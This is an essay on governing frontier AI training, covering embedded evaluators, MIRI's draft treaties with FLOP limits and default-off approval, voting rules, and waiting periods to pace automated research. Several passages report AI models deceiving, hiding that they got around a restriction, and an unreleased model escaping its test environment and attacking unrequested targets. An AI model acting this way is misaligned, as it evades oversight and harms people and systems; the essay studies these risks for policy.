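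The newer terms for METR's reviews of Anthropic are a clear improvement on the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's safety claims for METR using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have stopped publication, though it asked for no redactions. Under the newer terms, METR could publish its main conclusions on risk despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, and could tell readers whether a finding depended on information withheld from them.

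Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. An international committee would run into this problem constantly. The best evidence that a company has found a way to speed up its research may be a description of the method, and no American company would want to show that to a committee with Chinese members. The evaluators might have to give the committee only their conclusions, and its members would have to trust them without being able to check the evidence.

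OpenAI's programme started a month later and is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

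*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six from Apollo will check whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. If an employee tells the team something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

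The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behavior. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but the company approves its staff and decides whether they get more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not employee-like.

It also describes the restriction that matters most for successor training, which is that Transluce may not publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will work with at least one. Those results go unredacted to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An evaluator could therefore find that a model building its successor was deceiving its developers and be unable to tell any government through its report.

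Altman had promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

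Even with good access, evaluators take time to reach and publish their findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the results on 19 May, 64 days after it ended. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models 113 days after the date it covered, partly because it had to wait for Anthropic's own report. If AI progress were ten times faster, 113 days would bring about as much progress as three years do at today's pace.

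*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that hackers could use, but it would be dangerous if it also delayed a private warning to a committee that could stop the run. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by having evaluators report a listed event to the committee within hours and argue with the company about the public version afterwards. No international body has a right to such a report today.

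### Disagreement, dependence and values

Experts with full access may still disagree. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on safety tests may only mean that the developers trained the model to pass them. Without agreed methods, experts rely on personal judgment that outsiders cannot examine. A committee working this way could split for the same reasons a council does, and governments would have little basis for choosing between the two sides.

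The committee would do better with narrow questions. Whether a model switched off its monitoring can be answered from the logs, and members could settle it in a day or two by majority vote, with a published dissent. If they were asked whether the next model is safe to train, they would fall back on their general views about AI. A company requesting approval is asking something closer to the second question, so a committee is likely to be more useful for halting runs than for approving them.

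Independent experts are also scarce. Few people understand the most advanced models well, and many of them work for the companies, used to work for them or would like to. The companies also choose their own evaluators, a concern experts raised in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. But evaluators still have a reason to soften their criticism if the company can decline to invite them back.

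An international committee could appoint the evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on the companies. Secrecy would still be a problem. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside more than one lab at a time, to protect trade secrets. But if each expert knows only one company, nobody can judge whether a rival is further ahead or taking greater risks, so the committee would need at least a few members who could compare them all.

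Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions about development. Giving the committee a mandate to raise an alarm would address this, but it would also give companies and governments more reason to influence every finding, so they would lobby harder over who sits on the committee.

Expertise cannot answer some questions. Experts might estimate that the next model has a 1% chance of escaping control and a good chance of speeding up cancer research. Whether to take that risk depends on how people value the benefits and the danger, and machine learning specialists have no special authority on this. The European Central Bank faced a milder version of the problem in May 2020, when Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the bank hadn't shown that it had properly weighed the economic side effects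 of an earlier bond-buying programme.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose giving such questions to a citizens' assembly. Its members would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lottery and have experts brief them before they decide.

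Landemore and Tang base their proposal on a comparison between the AI race and a stag hunt, a game in which everyone gains most by cooperating but gives up if they expect others to desert. On this view, companies and countries would prefer a shared slowdown to a risky lead, but hold back mainly because they doubt their rivals would keep to it. They need proof of what the others are doing, from a source they all trust. Evaluators inside the companies could supply some of that proof, but they can't reassure a rival government if they work at a company's invitation and judge it by its own risk limits.

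An assembly's account might be more credible than that of a company's guests, though its members would depend on the same evaluators for their facts. The assembly would also help only governments that prefer a shared slowdown. A government that would rather win the race could use better information about its rivals to decide when to speed up.

Assemblies are slow as well. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis had 100 members from around the world, chosen by lottery. They deliberated online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, and many needed interpreters. If AI research moved ten times as fast as it does today, about two years' worth of progress at today's pace would happen in those 11 weeks. National assemblies often take longer, because they meet only at weekends. France's convention on climate policy ran from October 2019 to June 2020.

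An assembly could still settle some questions before an emergency, such as how much risk is acceptable and which events should always stop a run. The experts would then only have to decide whether such an event had happened. A permanent assembly could keep these limits up to date without a new lottery each time, perhaps by replacing a third of its members every year and meeting every few months. China, with about a sixth of humanity, would be hard to include because its government would have to let randomly selected citizens say in public that a Chinese training run should stop.

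## The case for banning training unless it is approved

Councils, expert committees and citizens' assemblies all need time to decide. If training above a limit is banned unless approved, a run of that size has to wait for their decision, whereas a rule that allows training by default lets it continue in the meantime.

The company in the opening example wants to begin training a successor model on Monday, but the council might need 90 days to decide. If AI research ran at ten times today's pace, a default-on rule would allow as much progress before the vote as research now makes in about two and a half years. Under a default-off rule, the model described in the company's file could still be its newest when the members voted.

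Supporters of the rule conclude that slow decisions delay benefits but don't reduce safety. People get better medicines and cheaper software later than they could have, but a dangerous run doesn't begin just because the members were slow. This is mostly right, but delay can also reduce safety somewhat. While the council deliberates, the company keeps using the model that got around a restriction and hid it, even if the next model would have behaved better.

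### Two drafts from the same institute

The most complete example of a default-off rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would create a new international agency instead.

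Both drafts set the same limits. A training run below $10^{22}$ FLOP needs no approval. For a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the government must file a report in advance, including the training code, and the international body may monitor the run. They ban any larger run, and they also ban using more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train an existing model further. A government that discovers a run above the limits must report it and halt it without needing a vote, and training can resume only with the body's approval.

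These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement notes that about 30 models had passed $10^{25}$ by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach $10^{24}$. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips would reach it in less than three hours. No council could meet that quickly, which is a good reason to require approval before a run starts.

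The two drafts differ mainly in who decides and what happens if nobody does.

| Decision | Draft published with the book | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority | Both must agree |
| Approving a run between the two limits | Approved after 30 days' silence, unless the agency asks for more time | Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing, with no deadline |
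| Exempting a run from the ban | Two thirds of the council | The technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Majority | Both must agree |
| Emergency change to the limits | The Director-General alone, for 30 days | The Director-General alone, for 30 days |

Under Article IV of the book's draft, medium-sized runs can therefore start after a month unless the agency extends its review. It can do so as often as it likes, but it has to act each time, so an agency that had lost its budget would end up approving everything in this range by default. The US–China draft closes this gap because a run can't start while either inspector withholds approval, however long the disagreement lasts.

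That gives each country a veto over the other's medium-sized runs, and the text doesn't require the inspectors to give reasons. A well-funded university laboratory could pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week. During a trade dispute, a Chinese inspector could hold up an American laboratory's project, and an American inspector could do the same in China. Fear of retaliation might restrain both sides, or both might block everything. MIRI would presumably object to that less than most people would, since it wants AI development to stop, possibly for decades.

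### Deadlines and runs already under way

The US–China draft sets short deadlines for governments under suspicion. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint from another member and five days to answer it. If the council calls for an inspection, the government must open the site within 24 hours. But the council has no deadline for calling one, and a pause in training lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue. This lack of time limits is consistent with a default-off rule for approving runs, but it is a weakness when the council has to act against somebody who is already breaking the rules.

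Tightening the limits is easier than loosening them, but only for a month. The Director-General, who heads the coalition's technical body, can change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, a condition that probably couldn't justify raising one. After 30 days the change lapses unless the council approves it. In the US–China draft, that approval requires both countries to agree, so either could restore the looser limit by doing nothing. Scher and colleagues point out that the need for consensus protects the agreement against pressure to relax it, but it also makes it harder to tighten limits that have become too loose.

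States could instead let an emergency reduction stand until the council voted to reverse it. But one overcautious official, with the support of one country, could then shut down an industry permanently.

The US–China draft has a similar problem once a run has started. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring turns up worrying behavior, but each council member can veto its decisions. Read literally, this allows the United States to cancel a pause on an American company's run, and China to do the same for a Chinese one. Both countries must agree before a run begins, but either can keep it going afterwards, so the rule becomes default-on even when monitoring has turned up worrying behavior.

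One way to avoid this is to make approvals expire. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who would also use a computing limit to stop large training runs, describe chips that can do only a fixed amount of computing before they need a new licence. When the allowance is used up, the chip shuts down or slows severely. The run would stop unless the members agreed to renew the licence, so they would no longer have to agree on a halt. If each licence covered a week's work, a run could continue for at most a week during a dispute.

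Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version using the chips' built-in software could be ready within a year. A determined owner might tamper with it or forge a licence, and more secure hardware would take several years. They also suggest that renewals could be automatic in normal times. That would save a lot of work, but it would make the system default-on again, since somebody would have to decide to refuse a renewal.

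### Who has to find the votes

Three existing arrangements show how much depends on which side has to gather support before the time runs out.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the executive council's 41 members (31 votes) reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accusing state nor the accused one can vote. Inspectors continue their preparations while the council decides.

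The treaty banning nuclear tests puts the burden on those who want an inspection. Its executive council would have 96 hours to decide on a request, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour, so an inspection would not take place if 29 supported it and the rest abstained. The treaty still isn't in force, so the council has never held such a vote.

The UN sanctions on Iran worked more like the chemical weapons rule. When the Security Council lifted them after the 2015 nuclear agreement, it allowed any country in that agreement to report that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany made this report on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine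 votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months also won four. The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

| Decision | Who needs votes | How many | Time limit | If they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspection | Opponents | 31 of 41 | 12 hours | The inspection goes ahead |
| Nuclear test inspection | Supporters | 30 of 51 | 96 hours | No inspection |
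| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Opponents | 9 of 15, with no veto | 30 days | The sanctions return |
| Inspection under the US–China AI draft | Supporters | 2 of 2 | None | No inspection |

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons rule, but they almost reversed the vote. China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services and permanent inspectors at the data centres the other had declared, but a challenge inspection is supposed to find undeclared ones. Excluding the accused state from the vote would be an obvious improvement, but with only two members, the accuser would then decide alone. The book's draft, which requires a majority of 15 states, is closer to the chemical weapons rule.

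A favourable voting rule doesn't guarantee that governments will use it. The chemical weapons convention came into force in 1997, and no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since. The United States, Britain and France launched airstrikes a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. They had the right to request one, and stopping it would have taken a large majority of the council.

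The Iranian case shows a different limit. Russia and China argued that the three European governments had no right to start the procedure, and refused to recognise the result. The default formally restored the sanctions without a vote, but it couldn't make Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, enforce sanctions they considered illegal. If a default stopped an American or Chinese training run, the host government could likewise argue that whoever invoked it had no right to do so.

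A rule can also force the council to vote quickly without making either side's preferred outcome the default. The test ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run it, gives the full conference 24 hours to reach consensus, after which it decides important questions by a two-thirds majority. The book's draft has a similar 24-hour clause for changes to the AI limits, followed by a majority vote. The US–China draft had to drop this clause because a vote between two members cannot break a tie.

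### What a queue does to the pace of progress

MIRI's limits would ban nearly every leading model outright. A milder rule might set the limit near the size of today's largest runs, with regulators intending to approve some requests to exceed it. The pace of AI progress would then depend on how long each review took.

If AI research ran at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of current progress would take about five weeks. Suppose a company builds its next model in that time, which would require shorter training runs than the largest ones today. A review then takes 13 weeks, slightly longer than the eleven weeks METR spent studying Anthropic's progress, and the company cannot start another model until the review ends. Each cycle lasts 18 weeks instead of 5, which makes progress 3.6 times slower, reducing it from ten times today's pace to about 2.8 times.

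A 13-week review would also cap new models at four a year, even if AI researchers became so quick that building one took almost no time. The cap would work without anyone having to measure the speed multiple or declare an emergency.

The body could save time by approving a series of runs at once, within limits fixed in advance. The company might have to stay below a certain amount of computing, use only approved training methods and stop if a model failed a listed safety test. Breaking any of these conditions would end the approval, and the company would have to apply again. If $b$ is the number of weeks needed to build each model, $R$ the length of the review and $n$ the number of models it covers, progress slows by a factor of

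$$\frac{b + R/n}{b}$$

| Models covered by each review | Weeks per model | Slowdown | Overall pace, compared with today | Progress between reviews, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3.6 times | 2.8 times | 1 year |
| 2 | 11.5 | 2.3 times | 4.3 times | 2 years |
| 4 | 8.25 | 1.65 times | 6.1 times | 4 years |
| 10 | 6.3 | 1.26 times | 7.9 times | 10 years |

Approving four models at once recovers much of the lost speed. But the fourth would be built by a model three generations beyond the one the reviewers had examined, so they would be relying heavily on the conditions they had written. Series approval makes more sense for small variations on a model the body already understands. Both MIRI drafts allow something like this on a small scale by letting the body approve a set of minor changes before a run begins. The US–China draft also restricts medium-sized runs to a list of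 permitted training techniques.

The body would also need enough reviewers to keep up with requests. Six companies, each on an 18-week cycle, would submit about 17 requests a year. A team that takes 13 weeks over each request can handle four a year, so the body would need five teams. With only one team, each company would get a decision every 78 weeks. A government that wanted to ban AI development without admitting it could refuse to pay for more reviewers, while companies would use the backlog to argue for faster and shallower reviews.

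All of this assumes that the company stops improving its AI while it waits. If its existing models kept doing research at ten times today's pace for the full 18 weeks, the next model could contain about three and a half years of progress instead of one. The real figure would probably be lower, because some of those improvements could only be tested by training a new model. Still, the council would have reduced the number of new models much more than the pace of progress, and each model it was asked to approve would be a bigger advance on the last.

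### Better software and the same FLOP

MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training because better software gradually makes any FLOP limit too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could match a model trained today with $10^{24}$ FLOP by using only $10^{22}$, which would need no approval. Chan and colleagues assume a faster rate, a halving every 4.5 months, at which this would take two and a half years.

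Automated research at ten times today's pace would shorten the two estimates to five months and three months. The Director-General's emergency power wouldn't help for long. On the slower estimate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 2.5 during a 30-day emergency reduction in the limit. If the old limit returned because the council could not agree, it would allow considerably more capable models than it had a month earlier.

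Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues point to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate, it cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who reviewed the limit once a year could miss a change like that until somebody had already used it.

Scher and colleagues agree that FLOP is only a stand-in. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas anyone with access to the code can estimate how much computing the training will use. They therefore set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, and have the technical body test new models and revise the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a more specific method, in which the regulator lowers the limit whenever a model reaches an existing level of ability with less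 computing than before. This would work well for gradual improvements, but the regulator would always be reacting to a model that somebody had already trained.

Companies might also divide a large run into pieces that each stay under the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that limits built into individual chips are vulnerable to this unless someone adds up the computing across data centres. They cite work from Google DeepMind in which widely separated chips trained a model with about a hundredth of the usual communication between them. To address this, the MIRI drafts would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and would restrict research on training methods that could get around the monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site.

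The research restrictions would cover better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or designing materials, would remain legal. To check compliance, Chinese and American officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in companies that used to build leading models. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They compare the restrictions with the American law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it.

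They also concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but call it necessary in this case. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes checking compliance with the research ban as one of the plan's weak points, because the checks depend on people doing the research. If AI models did most of it, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone, anywhere, was using a model to think about AI development, which Scher considers a much harder problem.

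That was in August 2025. A year later, by Anthropic's count, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to take effect before such models existed, and they acknowledge that controlling how people use finished models would require more invasive measures. An agreement signed now would probably need those measures from the start. Otherwise the ban would stop the next large training run, but companies would keep using thousands of copies of the current model to look for ways to make large runs unnecessary.

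### Exemptions and false alarms

Under a strict ban, many people will have good reasons to seek an exemption. Both MIRI drafts list safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates, and both allow an exempt run to exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP. The book's draft requires two thirds of the council to vote for an exemption. The later US–China draft makes exemptions easier to get in one respect, because it lets them stand unless the United States or China objects. This reverses the ban's own default, which prohibits training unless it is approved.

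The ozone treaty gives some idea of what might happen. Rich countries agreed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, except where users had no practical substitute. The American exemption for 2005 was about 37% of the country's 1991 use. By 2016, the last year American strawberry growers received one, the exemptions covered less than 1%. The exemptions delayed the ban by a decade for some farmers but did not end it.

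AI exemptions would be harder to limit than those for methyl bromide. Growers gradually found substitutes for methyl bromide, so they had less reason to request exemptions. A company that wanted to train a medical model could argue, perhaps correctly, that the best medical model is a very capable general one. As AI became more useful, the technical body would receive more of these requests, and they would be better funded.

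An automatic stop can also do harm by coming at the wrong time. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, the markets closed for the day. A fall in prices closed them that same day. They closed again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

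The two limits were so close together that investors who saw prices nearing the first had reason to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices towards the second. American markets use wider limits, of 7%, 13% and 20%. These halted trading four times in March 2020, and regulators kept them. Halting trading at set limits was a reasonable idea, but the Chinese limits were too close to the market's ordinary movements.

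An AI ban could cause a similar rush before it came into force. Under the MIRI drafts, companies could keep using models they had already trained, subject to the limit on further training, so every company would have a reason to finish the largest run it could once negotiations looked likely to succeed. In the 2025 talk, Scher raised the related worry that a government expecting inspectors in a year's time might set up a secret data centre first. Negotiators could discourage the rush by announcing a cut-off date early and banning the use of any larger model trained after it. This would be less effective against secret data centres, because a government that hid one would presumably hide the models too.

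MIRI relies mainly on the 30-day expiry and the council's vetoes to guard against false alarms after the agreement takes effect. These protect companies well against an official who panics. But companies would adapt to the rule, as traders did to the Chinese circuit breaker. A company that expected an emergency reduction might hurry to finish a run, or postpone its most alarming experiments until the reduction lapsed.

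### Cheating, rivals and political will

Whether a default-off rule works depends on whether anyone can train a large model without approval. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate. New chips are easier to track. In a talk, Scher estimated that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could track the processors as they leave the factory. Chips that companies already own are a bigger problem, and their number grows with every month of sales.

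A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and starting a large run. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would force such a country to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding its industry. They decided against it because people could then no longer use existing AI safely. This seems a reasonable trade, but it might leave other governments only months to respond. The agreement lets them escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. This resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, except that the parties would have agreed in advance on what justified an attack.

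A default-off rule would not bind countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. So a rule between the two would be worth having even without the rest of the world, as long as they used the time to bring others in.

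Critics also worry that tracking chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up in charge of it. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Someone who expects AI to remain a powerful but ordinary technology would see much less benefit from the surveillance.

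The same disagreement affects how long the ban should last. Scher and colleagues want it to continue until researchers have a record of solving safety problems over several years, and doubt that a five-year pause would be enough. They are also sceptical that AI could do the safety research quickly, since the models would have to be trustworthy before anyone could rely on their work. A government that thinks the danger is smaller could still adopt a default-off rule with a higher limit and an expiry date, because the argument about slow councils applies equally at $10^{24}$ or $10^{27}$ FLOP.

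Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign their agreement, and propose reaching it in stages. The first stages include a joint declaration, secure channels between American and Chinese officials, and advance notice of major training runs. Notice is necessary because a body can't approve or refuse a run it doesn't know about. The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but not to tell each other before a large run begins.

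## The case for slowing the research itself

The arrangements described so far are meant to shorten the delay before a decision or make that delay less dangerous. Pacing would instead lower the speed multiple. In the earlier example, AI made 17 months of progress during the 52 days it took to halt a run. If companies had held their research to twice today's pace instead of ten times, AI would have made about three and a half months of progress, even if the council had still taken 52 days.

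In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. People who want to slow the research think institutions can't become fast enough to keep up, so the research has to wait for them. This plan still depends on slow institutions to impose the limit, but they would have to do it only once, and they could take months if they finished before research sped up.

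### From an option to a plan

In 2026, most of the argument for slowing AI research came from the companies doing it. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. Under its conditions, several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start and end a pause and who would settle disputes. Anthropic expected to join a pause that met these conditions.

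Proof that companies have paused is the hardest condition to meet. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its equipment has many other uses. A company that secretly continued could take the lead. Any single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change which company led.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Someone who thinks a slowdown may never be necessary could easily support this request, so the signatures are better evidence of support for preparing to slow down than for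 slowing down.

By the end of the summer, some of them wanted more than preparation. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In early September, Pachocki called for an industry slowdown, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). Altman then told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement could be difficult.

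The fullest argument that month was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for Amodei's change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and some had sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers.

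Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

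The September plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and companies would agree on common standards and limits, and democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law with five elements. The most original is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and rules for pacing the most advanced models generally.

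Under the proposal, a company that has trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland (2026) reproduces the passage containing this proposal in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

The rule limits only one use of a model. During the wait, a company could test the model and, if the other safety rules allowed it, sell it to hospitals or banks. Its researchers could also keep using the previous model, so their assistant would be at least two months old.

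A 60-day waiting period becomes more restrictive as research speeds up, even if the rule stays the same. If research moved at twice today's pace, a 60-day-old model would be behind the newest one by four months of progress at today's pace, and at ten times the pace it would be 20 months behind. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which nuclear engineers use to slow a chain reaction.

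The waiting period would also give regulators time to study a model before it starts building its successor. METR needed eleven weeks to measure Anthropic's progress, which would fit within a ninety-day wait but not a sixty-day one. When the wait ends, the company may use the model unless the agency has extended the period, so a deadlocked agency would let the model through. Amodei does want the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, to avoid secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but still expects disputed judgments, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

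### How much time it would buy

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The group's model of automated research gives some idea of what the wait would achieve. The first two columns of results are Lifland's, and the last is Gould and Bostock's.

| Waiting period | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
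|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland's estimates are midpoints of very wide ranges. Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

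The delay is modest because research continues with the best model that has completed its waiting period, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind the newest one. They conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The AI Futures Project has floated a nine-month wait.

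Companies might also find ways around the limit. If the wait applies only to "significantly" better models, a company could release many improvements that are each too small to trigger it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up.

In annawang's design, the company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the waiting period starts when the auditor receives it. The hash lets the auditor check later that the company is using the version it registered, without the company having to hand over the weights. Until the wait is over, the company may continue training the model but may use the registered version only for safety testing. Each later version needs its own hash and wait. The auditor could allow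 early use of one named version in an emergency, for example to stop another model that is already causing damage.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would not let a company use a model for AI research until the public has it, according to AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026). Releasing a powerful model is risky because users may get around its safeguards. But Patel considers it riskier to let the model build its successor, so he thinks a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should not trust it with AI research either.

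This amendment would let outsiders examine a model before it had much influence on the next one. It would also stop a company from pulling far ahead of what the public can see. But it would reward releasing models. A company with a model that is excellent at hacking would have to either publish it or give up using it for research, and a company under competitive pressure might publish too early.

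### What Anthropic and OpenAI have offered

Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure on AI companies from investors who want new models quickly. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

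The company also postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has held back full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones.

Amodei calls a six-week delay in training "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Both may be right, because the company loses six weeks in the race to release its next model, but its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use them when training starts. A pause in training therefore slows AI progress much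 less than a pause in research would.

No law requires Anthropic to do any of this. The METR staff in Anthropic's offices could report a broken promise, but they couldn't stop the company from using a model on day three.

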